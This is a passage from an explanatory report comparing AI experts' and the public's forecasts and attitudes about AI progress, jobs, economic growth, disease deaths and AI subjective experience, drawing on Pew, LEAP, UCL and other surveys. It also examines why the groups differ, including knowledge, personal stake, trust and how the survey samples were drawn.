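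The same seems to be true of software. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When LEAP asked in April 2026, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public did not expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks until 2037, while the experts expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2028. The public's forecast implies that AI will take 11 years to go from three hours to eight, although it had just gone from 1.5 hours to three.

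Murphy and colleagues note that both experts and superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament significantly underestimated AI progress up to 2025. The public's forecasts may be less accurate on average, but experts' forecasts have not been a reliable standard for judging them.

### Does faster progress mean more benefit?

Someone can expect AI to become extremely capable and still expect it to do little good. LEAP's summer 2026 survey partly tests this, because respondents made forecasts for both slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Members of the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but thought the speed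 of progress would make less difference.

So even when both groups imagine the same advances in AI, the public expects less from them, at least for these diseases. Persuading people that AI will improve quickly might therefore not make them as hopeful as the experts. Many forecasters who were skeptical about new treatments in the near term attributed the deaths to poverty and weak health systems, which better AI wouldn't automatically fix. Forecasters also didn't expect much effect on happiness. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and no group's median forecast exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

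### Jobs

The public worries more than experts do about job loss, and also expects more of it. When Pew asked how AI would affect the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, 64% of adults expected fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. Only 5% of adults and 19% of experts expected more. A third of the experts thought AI wouldn't make much difference, compared with 14% of adults. Still, about twice as many experts expected fewer jobs as expected more.

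LEAP's experts were similarly cautious about the near future. According to *Introducing LEAP*, they expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

Experts and the public disagreed most about productivity. Pew found that 74% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. This 57-point gap is wider than the 52-point gap over personal benefit. It is a little surprising that so many adults expect AI to eliminate jobs but so few expect it to raise productivity, because a company that produces as much with fewer workers has become more productive. Perhaps many people imagine AI doing the work instead of them, and don't think of that as making them more productive.

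Pew also asked about ten occupations, and Stanford HAI reports the results. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and the groups were within two points of each other on journalists and software engineers. Experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). The public was more likely than experts to expect fewer jobs for teachers (43% against 31%) and doctors (28% against 18%).

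The answer on truck drivers fits the idea that the public underestimates AI, as does LEAP's finding that the public expected fewer self-driving taxis than experts did. But the public expects AI to replace more teachers and doctors than experts do. Experts could be right to expect heavy losses in particular occupations and smaller losses overall if AI creates other jobs or demand for human work grows elsewhere. They may also be wrong, and people who are good at building AI don't necessarily know much about labor markets.

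### Economic growth and policy

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from 69 academic economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, above the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. Every group also expected a small fall in the share of people who are working or looking for work, roughly what an aging population would cause.

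This much agreement is striking, given the 48-point gap in Pew's survey over whether AI would be good for the economy. The two surveys used different samples, and Karger and colleagues asked for a growth rate while Pew asked for an overall judgment. Still, the comparison suggests that people can be gloomy about the economy without expecting weak growth. They may expect growth to continue but doubt that they will share in it.

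Karger and colleagues also asked the experts what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. The experts expected annual economic growth of around 4% in this scenario. They expected the share of people working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

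The groups forecast similar growth but wanted different policies. Experts strongly favored targeted help such as retraining. The public supported retraining but also backed a job guarantee and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. People who expect to lose from AI have an obvious reason to want such protection, although people also support these programs for reasons unrelated to AI.

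### When might AI have experiences of its own?

AI researchers and the public are closer in their views on when AI systems might have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the system, as there is for a person in pain. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and 838 US adults, how likely it was that such systems would exist by certain dates. The table gives the median probabilities.

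| By | AI researchers (%) | US adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 5 |
| 2034 | 25 | 30 |
| 2100 | 70 | 60 |

The public gave higher probabilities than the researchers for the two earlier dates but a lower one for 2100, with gaps of between 4 and 10 percentage points. The median adult gave a 25% chance that such systems would never exist, compared with 10% for the median researcher. Nobody can score these forecasts the way LEAP scores its own, because there is no agreed test for whether an AI system feels anything.

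## Why the groups differ: knowledge, personal stake, trust and sampling

Lower forecasts explain only part of the public's pessimism. On LEAP's questions about disease deaths, the public expected less benefit than experts did even from the same advances in AI. The rest of the gap might come from what people know about AI, what they stand to gain from it, or how much they trust the people in charge of it. Some of it may come from who ends up in an expert sample.

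### Knowledge and use

In 2024, 98% of the AI experts surveyed by McClain and colleagues had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of US adults. Among those who had used one, 61% of experts and 33% of adults found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Someone who gets good help from AI every week will naturally expect more of it than someone who has never tried it, or who tried it once and got a poor answer.

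Experts also thought more highly of what AI could already do. Among experts, 51% said it would drive people around better than a human driver, compared with 19% of the public, and 41% said it would make better medical diagnoses than doctors, compared with 26%. But experts were more likely than the public to say AI would be worse than people at writing songs (62% against 43%) and news stories (47% against 41%), partly because fewer experts were unsure.

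Chatbot use is unlikely to account for the whole gap, though. Pew doesn't report chatbot users' views separately, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country. Since 17% of the public expects this, the shares would have to be about 31% of users and 10% of non-users. Users would still be 25 points below the experts.

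Some of that difference wouldn't be due to using chatbots, because people who like AI are more likely to try it. In Britain, regular users are more optimistic, but they also tend to be younger, male and better paid, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*.

Changes over time also count against the idea that people become more hopeful about AI as they become more familiar with it. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the share of US adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 40%, while the share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 38% to 51%. This evidence is limited, because people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and much of what they heard may have been bad news.

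Understanding AI may be related to attitudes differently from awareness of it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of North American and European surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more worried about certain risks or uses. Pew's experts fit this pattern, as most were hopeful and 70% were highly concerned about inaccurate information. If greater understanding causes these attitudes, teaching people about AI would make them more hopeful but also increase some of their fears.

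The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that AI researchers tend to blame public distrust of AI on a lack of knowledge, a view known as the "deficit model". The centre's summary doesn't give the percentage of researchers who hold this view. O'Donovan and colleagues, reporting on the same survey, found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. Researchers in companies, universities and the public sector were about equally likely to say that most people don't understand those risks. When asked for their single greatest worry about AI, 5.4% of researchers named the public's poor understanding of it, more than named existential risk.

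The usual reply is that people can judge how a technology affects their lives without knowing how it works. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, makes this argument in *What Do You Think About AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Modhvadia helped run a survey of 3,513 UK adults and found that people had nuanced views that didn't depend on technical knowledge. For example, Black and Asian respondents were more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing, which is known to affect minorities disproportionately.

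A cashier doesn't need to understand neural networks to have a sensible opinion about self-checkout, but people can't weigh uses of AI that they have never heard of. Only 18% of Modhvadia's respondents knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The public does lack some relevant knowledge, but supplying it might not make people more hopeful. Learning that software may help decide their benefits could easily make them less hopeful.

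### What experts stand to gain

AI experts have good reasons to want AI to succeed. Their salaries or research funding depend on AI, and their skills become more valuable as it spreads. This can affect even honest answers, because people easily believe that their own work does good.

If personal stake matters a lot, experts at AI companies should be more hopeful than experts at universities. The table gives Pew's results by employer and by sex.

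| Group | AI will be good for the US (%) | More excited than concerned (%) | AI will benefit me (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts at companies | 63 | 54 | 80 |
| Experts at universities | 55 | 45 | 75 |
| Male experts | 63 | 53 | 81 |
| Female experts | 36 | 30 | 64 |
| Men in the public | 22 | 15 | 31 |
| Women in the public | 12 | 7 | 18 |

Company experts were only 8 points more likely than university experts to be hopeful about AI's effect on the country. With about 210 company experts in the sample, that difference is barely more than chance could produce. If Pew had surveyed only university experts, the gap with the public would have been 38 points instead of 39. Company and university experts disagreed much more about AI companies, with university experts 21 points more likely to lack confidence in them. Where experts work seems to matter more for their opinion of the industry than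 of the technology.

This is a weak test of personal stake, because university researchers also benefit when AI does well, through grants, students and lucrative job offers. The answers from women in Pew's expert sample are a better test. Of these women, 64% expected to benefit personally, but only 36% thought AI would be good for the country. Many of them evidently expected to gain from AI without concluding that everyone else would.

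Evidence from outside the AI field gives more support to the personal-stake explanation. Simperl (2026) reports in *More fear than hope* that about two-thirds of British employers thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 28% of the public. Seven in ten employers expected AI to make jobs easier and more interesting, compared with 35% of workers. These gaps, roughly 39 and 35 points, are close to the one Pew found between experts and the public over AI's effect on the country. Most employers aren't AI experts, but like the experts, they are more likely to gain from AI than to lose a job to it.

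Personal stake might also explain why the groups differ on training data. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available material, much of it copyrighted, without explicit consent. Among practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI), 31% said yes, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a possible conflict of interest, because free access to data helps practitioners do research faster and advance their careers, while the public sees companies profit from other people's work.

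Loakman and Lin surveyed a small, non-random sample of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange website. The public respondents were unusually hostile to AI, with 83% saying that its current effect on society was negative.

The much larger UCL survey found almost no gap on a similar question. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 25% of industry researchers would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers would require the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the public. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion,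 about 49% of both the public and academics wanted explicit permission, as did 45% of industry researchers. Loakman and Lin's 27-point gap therefore probably reflects whom they reached more than a general conflict between experts and the public.

### Trust

Americans think less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, according to surveys of thousands of US adults by Walter and colleagues at the Annenberg Public Policy Center between 2023 and 2025. The main reason, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, was concern that AI research is producing dangerous unintended consequences. Politics doesn't seem to explain the difference, since opinion on AI science is much less politically polarized than opinion on climate science, according to Daily Protein Science's *Public Perceives AI Scientists As Less Prudent Than Climate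 Scientists* (2025). Attitudes barely changed between 2024 and 2025, even though AI became more visible in daily life.

The public may distrust AI scientists partly because of where they work. The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025* reports that, in a British survey about scientists in general, 87% of people trusted those at universities to follow rules and regulations, but only 48% trusted those at private companies, down from 57% in 2019. People who associate AI with large technology companies may therefore trust AI scientists less.

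It's less clear that distrust causes pessimism about AI. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will probably regard the people building it as reckless, so pessimism could cause distrust instead. Distrust also can't explain much of the gap between university experts and the public, because the two groups report similar levels of it. In Pew's data, 60% of university experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in AI companies, and 56% and 62% lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet 55% of the university experts thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 17% of the public.

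The groups do differ in how much they would trust AI itself. In Pew's survey, 51% of experts thought AI would one day be good enough for them to trust it with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public, and 63% of the public said this would never happen. Experts were also twice as likely to be comfortable with how much control they have over AI in their own lives (38% against 19%). These differences closely match the gap in hope, but they may be another way of expressing it.

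Older evidence suggests that the two groups also trusted different institutions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compares a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences with a 2018 survey of the US public. The researchers had a lot of trust in international and scientific organizations to shape AI in the public interest and little in militaries, while the public rated the US military among the most trustworthy institutions. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they may not reflect current opinion.

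### Who was in Pew's expert sample

Pew's experts differed from the public in many ways besides their expertise. Among them, 74% were men, 50% were Asian and 86% had a postgraduate degree. Most (66%) worked at a college or university, and 21% worked at a private company. Students made up 40% of the sample, and many of them also had paid jobs. If men, for example, are more hopeful about AI regardless of how much they know about it, a mostly male sample will make experts look more hopeful.

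We can check this by giving the expert sample equal numbers of men and women, as the public sample roughly has:

0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 36% = 49.5%

The experts' positive share falls from 56% to about 50%, and the gap with the public narrows from 39 points to about 33. Male experts were 41 points more hopeful than men in general, but the gap between female experts and women in general was only 24 points.

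The better figure depends on the question. If we want to know what AI experts think, the sample should have the same share of men as the field, which is mostly male. Comparing men with men and women with women makes more sense for finding out whether expertise is linked to hope about AI.

Race matters about as much. Among the public, 31% of Asian adults expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 15% of white adults (Pew's figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers). If the public had the experts' racial mix, about 24% would be positive instead of 17%. Both adjustments together would reduce the gap to about 25 points, assuming their effects add up. The make-up of the two samples could therefore account for around a third of the original gap.

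Other adjustments make little difference:

- **Age:** The positive share was 57% among experts under 30 and 54% among those aged 45 and over, so the large number of students probably didn't matter much.
- **Employer:** Giving company and university experts equal weight would raise the experts' figure to about 59%, which would widen the gap.
- **Uncertainty:** Leaving out everyone who was unsure doesn't narrow the gap. Even if every unsure adult had answered "positive", only 33% of the public would have been hopeful.

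The most important comparison missing from Pew's report is between the experts and other people with postgraduate degrees. Its appendix divides the public by sex, age and race, but not by education.

In Simperl's British figures, about six in ten male university students and four in ten female students thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 30% of men and 18% of women in the general population. The students were about as hopeful as Pew's male and female experts (63% and 36%), although most of the students presumably don't work on AI. They answered a different question from Pew's experts, in a different country and in 2026, and they may use AI more than most people do. But the result suggests that some of what looks like an effect of expertise may come from education, or from the kind of life that usually goes with it.

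How a survey finds its experts can matter even more than their sex or employer. Only 33% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expected AI's long-term effect on society to be positive, and 51% expected it to be negative. Their public was also gloomier than Pew's, with 10% positive, so the gap was 23 points. Although most of these respondents were European and were asked about roughly ten years ahead instead of 20, the practitioners' answers are a reason not to treat Pew's 56% as the opinion of the whole field.

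No adjustment can correct for people's reasons for joining the field or answering the survey. Someone who thinks AI will do much good is more likely to make a career of it, and someone who loses faith in it may leave. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to reply to Pew, which heard from only 12% of the experts on its list. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their own respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers. None of these surveys questioned the same people before they entered the field and again years later, which would be necessary to learn whether expertise makes people hopeful about AI or whether people who are already hopeful become experts.
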